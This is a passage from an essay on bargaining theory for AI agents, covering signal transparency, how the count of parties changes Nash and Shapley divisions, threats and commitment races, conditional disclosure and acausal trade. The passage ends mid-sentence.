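So a very informative signal can still be useless for securing cooperation. Two agents might learn that they share a developer, a programming language and 99% of their code. If the remaining 1% can change the decision without changing the signal, neither has a reason to cooperate. The spending check from an earlier section would have this effect if a mediator compared only the rival's main program and not the check that can overrule it.

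When deviations leave some trace, partial information can be enough. Duclaux and colleagues adapt programs such as DUPOC, the FairBot with a limited proof search, to work with beliefs. The adapted program considers each possible opponent and adds up the probabilities of those with which it would cooperate. It cooperates if the total reaches a chosen level, α. If it gives a 60% probability to an opponent that would return its cooperation and 40% to one that always defects, it cooperates when α is 0.5 and defects when α is 0.8. Unlike the original DUPOC, it can lose to a defector it misidentifies.

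The tests used eight programs in a prisoner's dilemma where the other player's cooperation is worth 3. A signal removed some share of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity, and this share varied from 0 (no information) to 1 (certain identification). The programs that were hard to tell apart were those that behave alike in one set of tests and those with similar code in another.

Full cooperation appeared abruptly as transparency increased. With α at 0.8 and signals based on behaviour, every equilibrium at a transparency of 0.47 was mutual defection. At 0.48, a fully cooperative equilibrium existed, and every simulated population in which successful programs spread reached it. With α at 0.5, the transition came at 0.14 for signals based on behaviour and 0.07 for signals based on code. Programs that required certainty needed full transparency to cooperate.

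These numbers probably don't carry over to other settings. Both players knew that the opponent was one of only eight programs. Some outcomes also depend on an unsolved problem about the length of proofs. Under the opposite assumption about that problem, high transparency still allows full cooperation, but there is no longer a single level of transparency at which it appears.

A signal is useful to a bargainer if it would change when the rival's answer to this particular offer changed. Duclaux and colleagues describe an agent that knows its rival only from a set of test cases. The rival can behave perfectly on all of them and do anything elsewhere, so the tests deter it from misbehaving only if it can't tell them from the real negotiation.

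## How the list of recognised agents changes a division

The standard rules for dividing a surplus start from a list of players, and a different list can give a different division. An agent may not know how many parties it is bargaining with, even if it can predict every answer its rival will give.

Suppose the agent and the rival have 12 units of electricity to divide. Each values every unit equally, and neither gets anything without an agreement. The Nash bargaining solution gives them 6 each. Now suppose the agent finds that the rival's side runs two programs, a negotiator and an approver, and that a deal needs the consent of both. *A solution for bargaining problems with coalition structure* (Bergantiños, Casas-Méndez and colleagues, 2007) states the Nash solution for any number of players as the division that maximises the product of everyone's gains. With three players the product is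 largest at 4 each, so the rival's side gets 8, even though the amount of electricity and the result of disagreement haven't changed.

The two programs needn't want separate shares for this to happen. If both want only a large total y for their side, the solution maximises

(12 − y) × y × y,

which again gives y = 8. With k programs on the rival's side, that side gets 12k/(k + 1) units, so three programs get 9 and eleven get 11.

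Deciding whether the approver belongs on the list takes judgement. If it only checks deals against a fixed spending limit, it restricts which deals are possible but has nothing to negotiate about. If it accepts or refuses a deal based on what the deal would lead to, it is a party to the bargaining. The evidence may not show which description is right because, as Kenton and colleagues showed, the number of agents can depend on the level of detail in the model.

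### Who belongs to a factory

Dividing the 12 units is a pure bargaining problem, meaning that nobody gains anything unless everyone agrees. In many other cases, some of the parties can manage without others. A common tool for these is the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953. It starts with a function v that gives the amount each group of players could produce on its own. Imagine that the players arrive one at a time in a random order, and that each receives whatever its arrival adds. A player's Shapley value is its average receipt over all the orders:

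φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ].

Here n is the number of players, and the sum runs over every group S that doesn't include player i. The fraction is the probability that exactly the members of S arrive before i.

Suppose a factory produces 12 units if its owner and at least one of two workers take part, and nothing otherwise. In a third of the orders in which the three can arrive, the owner comes first and adds nothing, and the next worker adds all 12. In the rest, a worker is already there when the owner arrives, so the owner adds 12. The owner therefore gets 8 units, or two thirds of the output, and each worker gets 2. If the workers count as one party, the owner arrives first half the time, and each side gets 6.

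The list can also change on the owner's side. Suppose two people own the factory and production needs both of them:

| Parties on the list | Owners' side | Workers' side |
|---|---|---|
| One owner, two workers | 8 | 4 |
| One owner, workers as one party | 6 | 6 |
| Two owners, two workers | 10 | 2 |
| Two owners, workers as one party | 8 | 4 |

The factory produces 12 units in every row, but the workers' share ranges from a sixth to a half.

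The list could also include past contributors. A worker might mention whoever built the factory to show that the owner contributes less than it seems. If the builder counts as another party that production needs, the owner's share does fall, from 8 to 5, but the builder also gets 5 and the two workers' combined share falls from 4 to 2. For a bargainer, a sensible cut-off is to count only parties that can still withhold something. This excludes a builder who has already handed over the factory, even if fairness requires that the builder get a share.

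### Worse off together

Counting as one party helps the two workers but hurts the rival's two programs. The owner needs only one worker and can replace either with the other unless they join forces. The agent needs both programs, so each program already has a veto. If they merge, they have only one veto between them, so their shares fall from 4 each to 3 each.

People can do worse by bargaining as a group than by bargaining alone, which economists call the Harsanyi paradox or the joint-bargaining paradox. The economist John Harsanyi pointed this out in 1977, according to Vidal-Puga (2005) in *The Harsanyi paradox and the "right to talk" in bargaining among coalitions*. Chae and Heidhues, in *Nash bargaining solution with coalitions and the joint bargaining paradox*, treat a group as an "institutional player" whose preferences combine those of its members. They show that forming a group isn't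 advantageous in pure bargaining but can be in other situations. Even then, some members may prefer to stay out. Upmann and Müller (2013), in *The Structure of Firm-Specific Labour Unions*, study two kinds of workers who can form either a joint union or separate unions, and find that at least one kind gains by resisting the joint union.

Chae and Heidhues's solution changes the Nash product by raising each player's gain to the power 1/c, where c is the size of that player's group. With the agent alone and the two programs in a group, it maximises

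a × b₁^(1/2) × b₂^(1/2),

which gives 6, 3 and 3. One of the axioms behind it says that if a group's members are all alike, each member gets what it would get if one of them bargained on behalf of the whole group.

Bergantiños and colleagues describe a bargaining procedure that shows where the paradox comes from. A random draw decides who proposes a division, which takes effect if everyone else accepts. If anyone refuses, the bargaining either starts again or, with some probability, ends in disagreement. When the parties are dividing a fixed amount that they value linearly, and disagreement is worth nothing, each party's expected share equals its probability of proposing. Three separate parties each propose a third of the time and expect 4 units. If the draw first selects a side and then a member of that side, the agent proposes half the time and each program a quarter of the time, so they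 expect 6, 3 and 3 units, as before.

Chae and Heidhues explain the paradox in similar terms, saying that a group that merges exchanges several "rights to talk" for one. Vidal-Puga therefore changes the draw so that each group's chance of proposing is proportional to its size. He applies this to an economy of three people in which two bargain as a unit against the third, but can't cooperate fully because they have different information. Each of the two expects about 1.135 if they bargain separately. As a unit, each gets 1.125 if both sides propose equally often. If each person keeps a right to talk, each of the two gets 1.167, so the paradox disappears in this example.

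This remedy can also reward a party that contributes nothing. Suppose two players must agree to share 1 unit, so each expects a half. Player 2 joins forces with player 3, who can neither produce nor prevent anything. Under Vidal-Puga's rule, player 1 gets 4/12, player 2 gets 7/12 and player 3 gets 1/12. He defends the result by arguing that someone who has to check with a husband or wife may get a better deal, because the other side must convince them both. That is reasonable if the spouse can refuse, but if the spouse always agrees, the other side has conceded more to get consent it already had.

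Imai argues in *Coalitional Effect in a Pure Bargaining Problem* that the paradox depends on what we mean by a group. Three players divide a sum of money. Player 1 values money linearly, while players 2 and 3 are averse to risk, with utilities equal to the square root of what they receive. The Nash solution gives player 1 half the money and the others a quarter each. If player 2 or 3 represents both, their joint share falls from 1/2 to 1/3. Imai objects that members of a group that can make binding contracts could agree on how to share the proceeds and then go on bargaining individually, instead of sending a single representative.

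Contracts of this kind can also change how averse to risk a member appears. Suppose players 2 and 3 agree that player 3 will receive an amount proportional to the square of their joint total. The square root in player 3's utility function cancels the square, so player 3 bargains like someone who isn't averse to risk. In Imai's model, this raises the pair's joint share to 2/3. An observer who inferred player 3's preferences from this behaviour would mistake the effect of the contract for player 3's original attitude to risk.

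### Splitting up on purpose

If a longer list increases a side's share, a single agent may gain by pretending to be several. Economists and computer scientists call this false-name manipulation and have studied it in detail for weighted voting games, in which each player has some number of votes and a group wins if its votes reach a quota. The Shapley–Shubik index, which is the Shapley value of this game, measures a player's power as the probability that the player brings the total up to the quota when players arrive in a random order.

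In *False-Name Manipulations in Weighted Voting Games*, Aziz, Bachrach and colleagues (2014) investigate how far a player can change its power by splitting its votes among false identities. They also consider mergers and annexation, in which one player absorbs others. Splitting can raise or lower the player's power. Suppose three players have 2, 1 and 1 votes. If the quota is 4, every player is essential and each has a third of the power. If the largest player then splits into two identities with one vote each, all four players are essential and the two identities together hold half the power. If the quota is 3, the largest player starts with two thirds of the power, and the same split reduces this to a half.

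*Worst-case Bounds on Power vs. Proportion in Weighted Voting Games* (2021) shows that when several large players may all split, this can't raise their total Shapley–Shubik power above twice their proportion of the votes. If they hold a fifth of the votes, they can get at most two fifths of the power. The unweighted Nash solution offers much less protection, since a side that passes itself off as eleven parties gets 11 of the 12 units, instead of the 6 it gets if it counts once.

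A manipulator may also find it hard to tell whether a split or a merger would help. Rey and Rothe (2013), in *False-Name Manipulation in Weighted Voting Games is Hard for Probabilistic Polynomial Time*, prove that both questions belong to a class of problems for which computer scientists expect no fast general method. But these results concern the hardest cases as the number of players grows. A manipulator can work out a four-player game by hand, so computational difficulty offers little protection in a small negotiation.

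### Ten copies of one program

It is sometimes unclear whether apparent parties are separate agents, even when none of them is a false name. Suppose ten servers run the rival's program, and every copy has the same utility function, which depends on the total electricity the ten receive. Together, the copies get 6 of the 12 units if they count as one party and about 10.9 if they count as ten.

One argument for counting the ten copies once is that if they all receive the same offer and the same information, they all accept or all refuse, so the agent needs only one favourable decision. Infra-Bayesian physicalism would also list them as one computation. The copies also have nothing to bargain over among themselves, because they want the same thing.

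It is hard to decide when two programs stop being copies. The rival's owner could change each program slightly so that their answers differed in a few unimportant cases, and then claim to have ten decision procedures. Grouping programs by their preferences would prevent this, but the owner could then make each program's preferences slightly different. Counting the ten copies once also looks harsh if each cares only about its own server, because each would get 0.6 units while the agent gets 6. Ten people with similar tastes and similar ways of thinking would surely object to sharing one person's portion.

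One reason to count instances is that each server is a separate thing in the world. One copy may receive a message that the others miss, and may then refuse while they accept. Each server may also control its own switch, so an agreement with nine of them might not be enough. If the copies want separate shares, each has its own share to lose.

But copying takes few resources, and the unweighted Nash solution would reward it. The rival's first extra copy would raise its side's share from 6 units to 8, and a second would raise it to 9. The agent could respond by copying itself too. If each side ended up with ten copies, the two sides would be back at 6 units each, minus the electricity the copies used. Kosoy's doubt about where to draw the line between one copy and two also applies here.

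*Bargaining among Groups* (Chae and Moulin, 2004) derives from a set of axioms a family of solutions that includes compromises between these options. A group of c members has bargaining power proportional to c^α, where α is a constant that is at least zero. When α is 0, a group counts once, and when α is 1, its power is proportional to its number of members. If shares are proportional to bargaining power and α is 1/2, the ten copies get about 9.1 units. The axioms don't determine α, so the disagreement about how to count becomes a disagreement about α.

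Another approach weights each side by the resources it controls, rather than by its number of copies. The weighted Nash solution maximises the product of the parties' gains, each raised to the power of that party's weight. When the parties divide a fixed amount that they value linearly, each therefore gets a share proportional to its weight. If the agent controls three times as much computing hardware as the rival, their weights are 3 and 1, and they get 9 and 3 units. If the agent divides its hardware equally among three identities, each has a weight of 1 and gets 3 units, for the same total of 9. The agent therefore gains nothing by splitting or copying itself, as long as its total hardware stays the same.

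Not every rule that uses resources gives this protection. In weighted voting, splitting a player preserves its total number of votes but can change its power, as the example with 2, 1 and 1 votes shows. A more basic objection is that the Nash solution already takes resources into account through the disagreement point. The agent already received a larger share in the earlier division of 10 units because of its generator, so weighting the gains by the generator would count it twice. Weighting by resources would also give nothing to a party that owned nothing, even if no deal could go ahead without its consent.

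It seems best to count identical copies with the same input and a shared utility function once, because they add no independent consent and no separate interest. This argument weakens as soon as the copies receive different information or want different shares, since they then start to resemble ordinary parties. Resources can still affect the division through what each side could do alone. Counting copies once also doesn't remove the incentive to create extra parties, since an owner can still build an approver that runs its own code and give it a real veto. The approver could then block a deal, even though the owner created it to get a larger share.

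### Two ways to get the list wrong

Suppose the agent and the rival are about to divide the 12 units equally when they discover a third program, which may or may not be able to block the deal. If it can block the deal and they leave it out, the deal fails and all three get nothing, when each could have had 4 units. If they include it and it turns out to be a timer that could never have blocked anything, they have reserved 4 units for a process that would have behaved the same way without the units. The agent and the rival then get 4 each instead of 6.

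In this example, leaving out a real party costs the agent 4 units, and including a false one costs it 2. Let p be the probability that the deal needs the third program's consent. If a failed deal can't be renegotiated, the agent expects 6(1 − p) units from leaving the program out and 4 from including it. It should include the program when

4 > 6(1 − p), or p > 1/3.

An agent may therefore do well to include something that probably isn't a party. If the parties can try again after a refusal, leaving out a real party does less harm, so including a candidate requires a higher probability that it is one.

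The calculation also changes if the third program belongs to the rival, because the 4 units reserved for it then bring the rival's side to 8. This gives the rival a reason to exaggerate the program's independence. The agent shouldn't rely on the rival's description, but it can check, as PrudentBot does, whether the program's cooperation is conditional. A timer, for example, would let the deal through however little it received.

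A list of individual parties may still leave out groups that can act together. Vohra and Ray (2025), in *Nash Bargaining in Coalitional Games*, extend the Nash solution to cases where several players can leave the negotiation as a group. They rule out any division that such a group could improve on for all its members, then maximise the product of the players' gains among the remaining divisions. Each player's gain is still its payoff minus what it could get alone, while what a group could get only restricts which divisions are allowed.

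Suppose three genuine parties are dividing the 12 units. One pair could secure 7 without the third party, and the other pairs could secure nothing on their own. The equal division gives the first pair 8, so its alternative makes no difference. If that pair could secure 9, it would reject the equal division, and the solution would become 4.5 for each of its members and 3 for the other party. An agent that had correctly identified all three parties, but not the connection between those two, would propose 4 each, and the pair would leave.

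## Threats, commitments and being recognised

Suppose the agent's generator has broken down, so neither the agent nor its rival gets anything without an agreement. An equal division of the 10 units would give each of them 5. The agent now meets a very simple program that demands 8 units and rejects every other division.

### A program that always demands eight

If the program is a fixed part of the environment, like a machine that runs only on 8 units, the agent should take the remaining 2. Refusing would leave the agent with nothing and wouldn't change the program's demand.

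But somebody may have written the program because they expected the agent to accept. The program is then as inflexible as the machine, but its designer would have chosen another number if the agent had a policy of refusing 8. The agent should therefore respond to the designer's procedure, just as it would bargain with the thermostat's manufacturer rather than the thermostat. A market or training process that keeps whichever demands succeed has the same effect as a designer.

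Appel, Kosoy's collaborator, makes a similar distinction in *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions??* He uses the game of chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve. If one car never had a steering wheel, the other driver should swerve, but it doesn't follow that they should also swerve for a driver who had other options.

To tell the cases apart, the agent has to judge whether the demand would have been lower if agents like it refused high demands. It can check whether the program's designer knew about the agent, and whether the designer makes lower demands of parties known to refuse. It can also check whether the program's owner has a particular use for the eighth unit, such as a machine that needs 8 units, because that need would be the same whoever the other party was.

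Standing firm helps an agent only if its policy affects whether the other side expects it to give way. Soares and Fallenstein discuss a game by Slepnev in which a person and an updateless agent each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each receives the number they wrote, and otherwise both get nothing. The agent can simulate the person perfectly. The person reasons that the agent will foresee a 9 and answer with 1, so the person writes 9. The agent does answer with 1, so the better predictor ends up with less. A policy of standing firm could have helped the agent by changing what the person expected, but someone who had merely heard that good predictors give way would have written 9 anyway, and both would have got nothing.

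Let s be the probability that the demand depends on the agent's policy. A policy of accepting gets 2 units either way. A policy of refusing gets 5 if the designer anticipates it and asks for 5 instead, and 0 otherwise. Refusing is better when 5s > 2, which means s > 0.4.

This comparison is between policies considered before any demand arrives. Once the agent faces a demand for 8, refusing leaves it with 0 units instead of 2, and the demand suggests that nobody expected it to refuse. A causal reasoner with no reputation to protect will accept, whereas an updateless reasoner will keep to its policy.

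An agent that makes an exception for demands nobody chose also gives designers a reason to disguise the demands they did choose. A designer could generate a thousand programs at random, release the one that demands 8, and claim that nobody chose the number. The agent can remove this incentive by treating every demand alike, but it will then sometimes refuse a machine whose demand really wasn't chosen by anyone.

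### Refusing some of the time

Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed accepting unfair demands sometimes, but just rarely enough that the other side expects to get less than it would from a fair split. If a fair share is 5 and the other side wants to keep x, the agent accepts with a probability below 5/x. For a demand of 8, the limit is 0.625, since 8 × 0.625 = 5.

| Other side keeps | Acceptance must be below | Agent's average at the limit |
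|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.833 | 3.33 |
| 7 | 0.714 | 2.14 |
| 8 | 0.625 | 1.25 |
| 9 | 0.556 | 0.56 |

The agent should set its probability of accepting further below the limit for larger demands, so that asking for 8 is worse for the other side than asking for 7. If the agent accepts 7 with probability 0.70 and 8 with probability 0.60, the other side averages 4.9 by asking for 7 and 4.8 by asking for 8.

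Against a real machine this policy gets about 1.25 units, less than the 2 from accepting but more than the 0 from refusing. If the demand depends on the agent's policy, the agent gets 5. Partial refusal therefore beats acceptance when

5s + 1.25(1 − s) > 2, or s > 0.2.

That is half the threshold for outright refusal, so the agent needs less evidence that a designer is behind the demand.

The policy wastes electricity when the parties sincerely disagree about what is fair. If the rival thinks it deserves 6 units, the agent accepts about five times in six, so the rival averages 5 units, the agent averages 3.33, and together they lose 1.67. If the rival thinks it deserves 8, they lose 3.75. The agent can't always accept sincere demands, because the rival would then gain by adopting a self-serving idea of fairness.

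The agent also needs to know how much the rival values each amount. If the rival's utility is the square root of what it gets, 8 units are worth only 1.26 times as much to it as 5, so an acceptance rate just below 0.79 is low enough to deter a demand for 8. An agent that used 0.625 would lose deals unnecessarily. If the rival has no use for fewer than 8 units, a fair split is worthless to it, and any chance of acceptance makes the demand worthwhile.

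Rare refusals are enough when disagreement is very bad for whoever makes the demand. In a version of chicken, both drivers lose 100 if neither swerves, and a driver who goes straight while the other swerves gains 5 and costs the other 1. Tossing a coin for who swerves gives each an average of 2. If the agent swerves 97% of the time, a driver who always goes straight averages

0.97 × 5 − 0.03 × 100 = 1.85,

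which is worse than the coin toss. But if the other driver goes straight regardless, the agent averages −3.97, when always swerving would have cost it only 1.

### Disagreement points that reward threats

A demand is a statement of what a party will accept, while a threat changes what happens if the parties don't agree. The usual bargaining rules measure gains from that outcome, called the disagreement point, so they reward threats.

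The cooperative-competitive value, or CoCo value, applies to two parties that can pay each other. Each starts with half of the largest total they could produce together. They then imagine a contest in which each tries to maximise its own payoff minus the other's. The loser of that contest pays the winner half the margin.

Suppose the rival controls all the switches in the building and the agent can only offer payment:

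| Rival's action | Rival gets | Agent gets |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the supply | 6 | 0 |
| Share the supply | 4 | 6 |
| Overload the agent's machines | 5 | −9 |

The largest total is 10, so each starts with 5. Without the third option, the rival wins the contest by 6, and the CoCo value is 8 for the rival and 2 for the agent. With the third option, the rival wins by 14 and gets 12, while the agent gets −2. The rival shares the supply and never overloads the machines, and the agent pays it 8 units for leaving them alone. Appel notes that, by the same arithmetic, a harmful option is worth a $500 payment if it costs its owner nothing and the other side would pay $1,000 to avoid it. The rule therefore encourages each side to invent more harmful options.

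Appel objects that the rival would not overload the machines if talks failed, because it could get 6 instead of 5 by keeping the supply. The rival names overloading as its fallback only because it expects the agent to settle. He first suggested using a disagreement point where each side's fallback is its best reply to the other's. This restores the division of 8 and 2, but a game can have many such pairs of fallbacks, and he had no principled way to choose among them.

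That remedy can also be unstable. If the rival got 6.01 instead of 5 from overloading, overloading would become its best reply, and the agent's share would fall from 2 to about −2.5.

One reader of the essay defended the CoCo value by arguing that an agent that can choose any policy may choose to carry out its threat if talks fail, and that this policy earns the most if the other side gives in. This is correct, but it assumes that the other side gives in, which a policy of refusal is meant to prevent.

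Appel later proposed the ROSE (random-order surplus extraction) value. The party with the initiative acts first, expecting the other to choose its own best reply, and pays the other just enough to choose the reply that produces the largest total payoff instead. The other party then proposes moving to the best outcome overall and keeps whatever that adds. The ROSE value averages the results over both orders, or over every order when there are more than two parties, much as the Shapley value does.

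In the example, the rival can get 6 by itself, so the agent pays it 2 units to share the supply. The rival ends up with 6 and the agent with 4, whether or not the rival can overload the machines. Appel proves that in one-sided cases like this, no other division has all of the following properties:

- Each party gets at least what it could secure alone.
- The parties produce the largest possible total.
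- Duplicate actions make no difference.
- The party that acts never loses by having more actions.
- A costless way of destroying the other's utility makes no difference.

The rival gets no share of the 4 units that cooperation adds, which seems harsh on parties that are merely useful. A baker who has already baked a loaf he has no use for would get about a cent for it, so he would have to agree on a price before baking.

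The ROSE value also remains vulnerable to conditional threats, which harm the other side only if it doesn't comply. Suppose the agent now chooses how to run its own machines. Full power gives it 8 and the rival 2, while low power gives it 3 and the rival 6. The ROSE value is 8 for the agent and 2 for the rival. Now suppose the rival becomes able to set a trap that wrecks the machines if they run at full power, leaving the agent with 0. The agent would respond to the trap by choosing low power, so a rival with the initiative can extract 6 instead of 2. When the agent has the initiative, the rival still gets 2. Averaging the two cases gives the rival 4 and the agent 6.

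A more destructive trap would not gain the rival anything more, because this one already makes full power the worse choice. Appel considers this a large improvement on the CoCo value but not immunity. If both sides developed enough traps, he expects the result to approach a coin toss over which side gets its way.

### Committing before looking

A party can also try to settle the division by committing itself before the other side does. *The "Commitment Races" problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) describes how this goes wrong for agents that care only about the consequences of their actions, and not about whether someone else's bullying created the situation. Such agents make threats when they expect them to work, and give in to commitments they learn about.

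Suppose each side can either bind itself to demanding 8 or examine the other first. The payoffs to the agent are:

| | Rival examines first | Rival commits |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent commits** | 8 | 0 |
| **Agent examines first** | 5 | 2 |

If the rival commits with probability c, committing is better for the agent when

8(1 − c) > 5(1 − c) + 2c, or c < 0.6.

In the equilibrium where both sides behave alike, each commits 60% of the time. They clash in 36% of games and average 3.2 units each, when they could have had 5. An agent that examines its rival and finds a commitment takes 2 units, although it might have got 8 by committing without looking. Recognising another agent's decision procedure can therefore leave an agent worse off, even if the examination uses no resources.

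Kokotajlo explains that the order that matters here is the order in which the agents learn about each other and make their choices, not chronological order. An agent may give in today to a commitment it predicts another agent will make next week, while a commitment made last week doesn't affect an agent that hasn't heard of it.

Well-meant commitments can clash too. Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that each bind themselves to punish bullying. One counts any demand above the Nash solution as bullying. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives both sides the same fraction of the most they could hope for. They meet years later and end up at war. The difference between the two rules can be small. Suppose an agent and a rival are dividing 10 units of electricity, and the agent's utility is the square root of its share while the rival's is linear. Nash gives the agent 3.33 units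 and Kalai–Smorodinsky gives it 3.82. If the agent is bound to demand 3.82 and the rival is bound to demand 6.67, their demands add up to 10.49 units, so they get nothing.

Kokotajlo argues that even clever agents could fail to see this coming, because the race pushes them to commit before they have thought enough. Another objection is that people rarely carry out ruinous threats. He replies that AI systems could bind themselves more easily, by altering their own code, and might have less reason to worry about reputation. He presents the argument tentatively, and it applies only to agents that give in to commitments. If most others refuse unfair demands, early commitments mostly lead to conflict.

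DiGiovanni (2023) points out in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* that making commitments depend on the other side's commitments doesn't settle disputes over which good outcome to choose. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research institute, observes in *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (2026) that credible commitments can support cooperation but can also lock in incompatible demands.

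Safe Pareto improvements are meant to make clashes less harmful. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* describes them as restrictions on commitments that cannot harm any party. In the example, the owners might arrange for a clash to leave each side with 2 units instead of 0, while their programs go on bargaining as before. Each side's average then rises from 3.2 to 3.92. The programs must bargain as before because, if they took the milder clash into account, committing would be at least as good as examining, whatever the other did. Both could then end up always committing, and each would get only 2.

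### Why updatelessness doesn't end the race

Information seems unable to harm an updateless agent, because the agent chooses its response to every observation in advance. It can learn that its rival has committed to 8 and still refuse.

Martín Soto argues in *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (2024) that updatelessness only moves the commitment race to an earlier point. The agent still has to choose a policy, and the best one depends on the beliefs it starts with. Letting its actions depend on what it learns helps the agent respond well in some situations but exposes it to exploitation in others. Soto claims that no rule can settle this trade-off for every set of beliefs.

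In the game above, an agent that initially believes its rival has a 30% chance of committing expects 5.6 units from committing and 4.1 from examining first, so it commits. If the rival starts with the same belief, it also commits, and both get nothing. Each has followed the best policy given its initial beliefs, without updating on anything.

Thinking can be risky in the same way as observing. An agent that has its rival's code doesn't immediately know what the code will do, and working that out amounts to observing the rival. So the agent must decide how long to think before fixing its policy. *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* lists this extension of the race into "logical time" as an open problem.

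One reply is that agents should choose their decision procedures strategically. An agent could first try to coordinate on a fair plan and, if that failed, hold the other side's expected payoff slightly below what the plan would have given it. The agent would then not have to concede when it discovered a commitment, and others would benefit from understanding the agent. Soto answered that the other side may have a different notion of fairness, or even a policy of punishing notions unlike its own. How likely that is depends again on the agent's starting beliefs.

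Another reply is that an updateless agent can adopt a policy of updating wherever that works best, so it should never do worse than an agent that always updates. But it judges what works best by its starting beliefs, and Soto thinks these will leave out a great deal in a world full of other agents. He grants that realistic agents may consider most thinking safe and manage to coordinate. His general claim seems right, and the replies mainly concern how often the problem would arise in practice.

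A more practical proposal is a compulsory delay before commitments become binding, during which each party can withdraw in response to what the others do. This would give agents time to discover that their commitments clash, but only if everyone has agreed to the delay beforehand.

### Showing and hiding a procedure

Whether an agent should let others read its procedure depends on what they would find. Suppose a designer can't read the agent and knows only the proportion of similar agents, *a*, that accept demands of 8, while the rest refuse. Demanding 8 earns the designer 8*a* on average, against 5 for a fair demand, so the designer demands 8 when *a* is above 0.625. Above that threshold, an agent that refuses gets 5 if designers can read it and 0 if they can't. An agent that accepts everything gets 2 if designers can read it, but 5 if they can't and most similar agents refuse.

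If agents with good policies usually reveal them, an agent that hides its policy may be giving away that the policy is bad. But it may also have innocent reasons for secrecy. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) points out that conditional commitments require agents to reveal their strategies or source code, which may be impractical. The code may also contain facts that the other side could exploit.

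Private information can prevent a deal even between parties that agree about what is fair. Suppose the rival thinks there is a 10% chance that the agent has a backup generator worth 6 units. The Nash solution gives the agent 5 units without the generator and 8 with it. Any agent would claim to have one, so the rival ignores the claim and offers 5. An agent that has the generator refuses and gets 6, while the rival gets nothing. An agreement would have produced 4 more units in total.

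The agent could show the rival its control system as proof. But suppose this would also show the rival how to disable the generator. The rival could then disable it and offer 5, which is less than the 6 the agent gets by keeping quiet. So the agent keeps quiet and the deal fails.

*Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) studies commitments that solve this kind of problem. An agent can bind itself to disclose private information only if the other side has made a suitable commitment. Here the agent would reveal its control system only to a rival already committed to leaving the generator alone and offering 8. The agent then gets 8 instead of 6, and the rival gets 2 instead of nothing. The rival's average over both possibilities rises from 4.5 to 4.7, so it has a reason to commit.

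DiGiovanni and Clifton prove a folk theorem that gives sufficient conditions for parties to reach, without a mediator, outcomes that are efficient after the fact, meaning that no alternative would be better for everyone given the private information they actually had. DiGiovanni and Clifton also construct programs that disclose private information conditionally, and show that these programs form approximate equilibria, in which no party can gain more than a small amount by switching to another program.

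As with other folk theorems, the result doesn't determine which efficient division the parties will choose. A rival could commit to offering 7 instead of 8, and the agent would still do better by disclosing than by running its generator. Both sides could also commit too early to different prices for the same disclosure, and then the agent would keep its secret and run its generator.

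## Bargaining with agents that cannot be observed

Two agents could be so far apart that no signal will ever pass between them. Neither could watch the other, read its code, propose a deal, check whether the other kept to it, or punish cheating. They may still have something to trade, because some agents care about what happens in places they will never see. A person who wants less suffering anywhere in the universe benefits when a stranger in a distant galaxy relieves some of it.

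An agent can learn about agents it cannot observe only through theory. It may infer from physics that the universe is big enough to contain many other thinkers. Theories of biological and cultural evolution suggest what those thinkers value, and decision theory suggests how they choose. All this evidence is about kinds of agent, so an agent may have good reason to believe that somebody wants libraries without being able to identify anyone who does.

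### Predicting a partner and resembling one

Suppose one agent wants there to be gardens, anywhere in the universe, and another wants libraries. If each can work out the other's decision procedure in enough detail, each can build some of what the other wants on condition that the other would do the same. This arrangement, called acausal trade, resembles the program games described earlier, except that each agent has to derive the other's program from theory instead of reading it.

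In evidential cooperation in large worlds, an agent reasons that many others think about this sort of problem as it does, so its own decision to help is evidence that they help too. It doesn't need a model of any particular partner. In *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, Treutlein (2023) treats this as the special case of acausal trade in which agents rely on their similarity instead of simulating each other. He thinks humans might manage it, whereas trade by simulation is probably feasible only for superhuman AI systems.

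He also doubts that a principled line separates the two. An agent has to work out what its choice implies about a similar but not identical reasoner, while that reasoner tries to work out the same thing about the agent. The agent's own commitments can affect the answer, so the commitment races of the previous section could happen here too.

### Oesterheld's argument

Oesterheld makes the case for cooperating with distant strangers in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (2017), starting with a game adapted from Douglas Hofstadter. Twenty people each send in the letter C or D without talking to each other. Sending C gives each of the other 19 people $2, and sending D gives the sender $5. Whatever the others do, a player gets $5 more by sending D. But each player gets $38 if all 20 send C and only $5 if all 20 send D. Hofstadter uses the term "superrationality" for cooperating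 here on the grounds that people who reason alike will reach the same answer.

In one variation, a postal worker reads the players' cards and reliably tells each of them that 18 of the other 19 will defect. A player who knows this learns nothing more about the others from her own choice, so she loses her reason to cooperate and defects too. She would also defect if he told everyone that the others would cooperate. An updateless player can keep her reason to cooperate by settling her policy before she hears the forecast.

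Oesterheld therefore expects superrationality to matter little between people on Earth, who usually know a good deal about each other. It should matter more between agents in parts of the universe that can't communicate, because they can't learn what the others are doing. Better information about the rival mostly helped the agent in the building, but here the agent's own choice can count as evidence because the agent knows so little about particular parties.

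The rest of the argument requires agents that reason alike, want different things, care about distant places, and can sometimes advance each other's values at little loss to their own. Suppose an agent that cares only about reducing suffering lives where little suffering remains. It can create 1 unit of value by its own standards, or 100 units by the standards of agents elsewhere that value art, science and happy lives. Somewhere else, an art lover lives among plenty of art and widespread misery. If both reason alike, each should help the other's cause.

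A simple calculation shows how far this goes. Let n agents make perfectly correlated choices. Each can produce b units for its own values, or c units for each of k others picked at random. If all of them help, an agent expects to be among the beneficiaries of n × k/n = k helpers, so helping is better when

kc > b.

The agent's own values get no priority in this comparison. Agents that take the benefits and never help don't affect the comparison, because they behave the same way whatever the agent does. An agent can also have reason to help others that could never help it in return, if its choice correlates with the choices of some agents that can help it.

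### Gardens and libraries

This calculation assumes that everyone faces the same choice. Treutlein drops that assumption by treating the problem as bargaining under incomplete information. Each of n agents has a type, which specifies what it values and what its resources can do. An agent knows its own type and has a belief p(t′ | t), the probability that an agent of type t gives to any other agent being of type t′. If utilities from different regions simply add up, the expected utility of an agent of type t is

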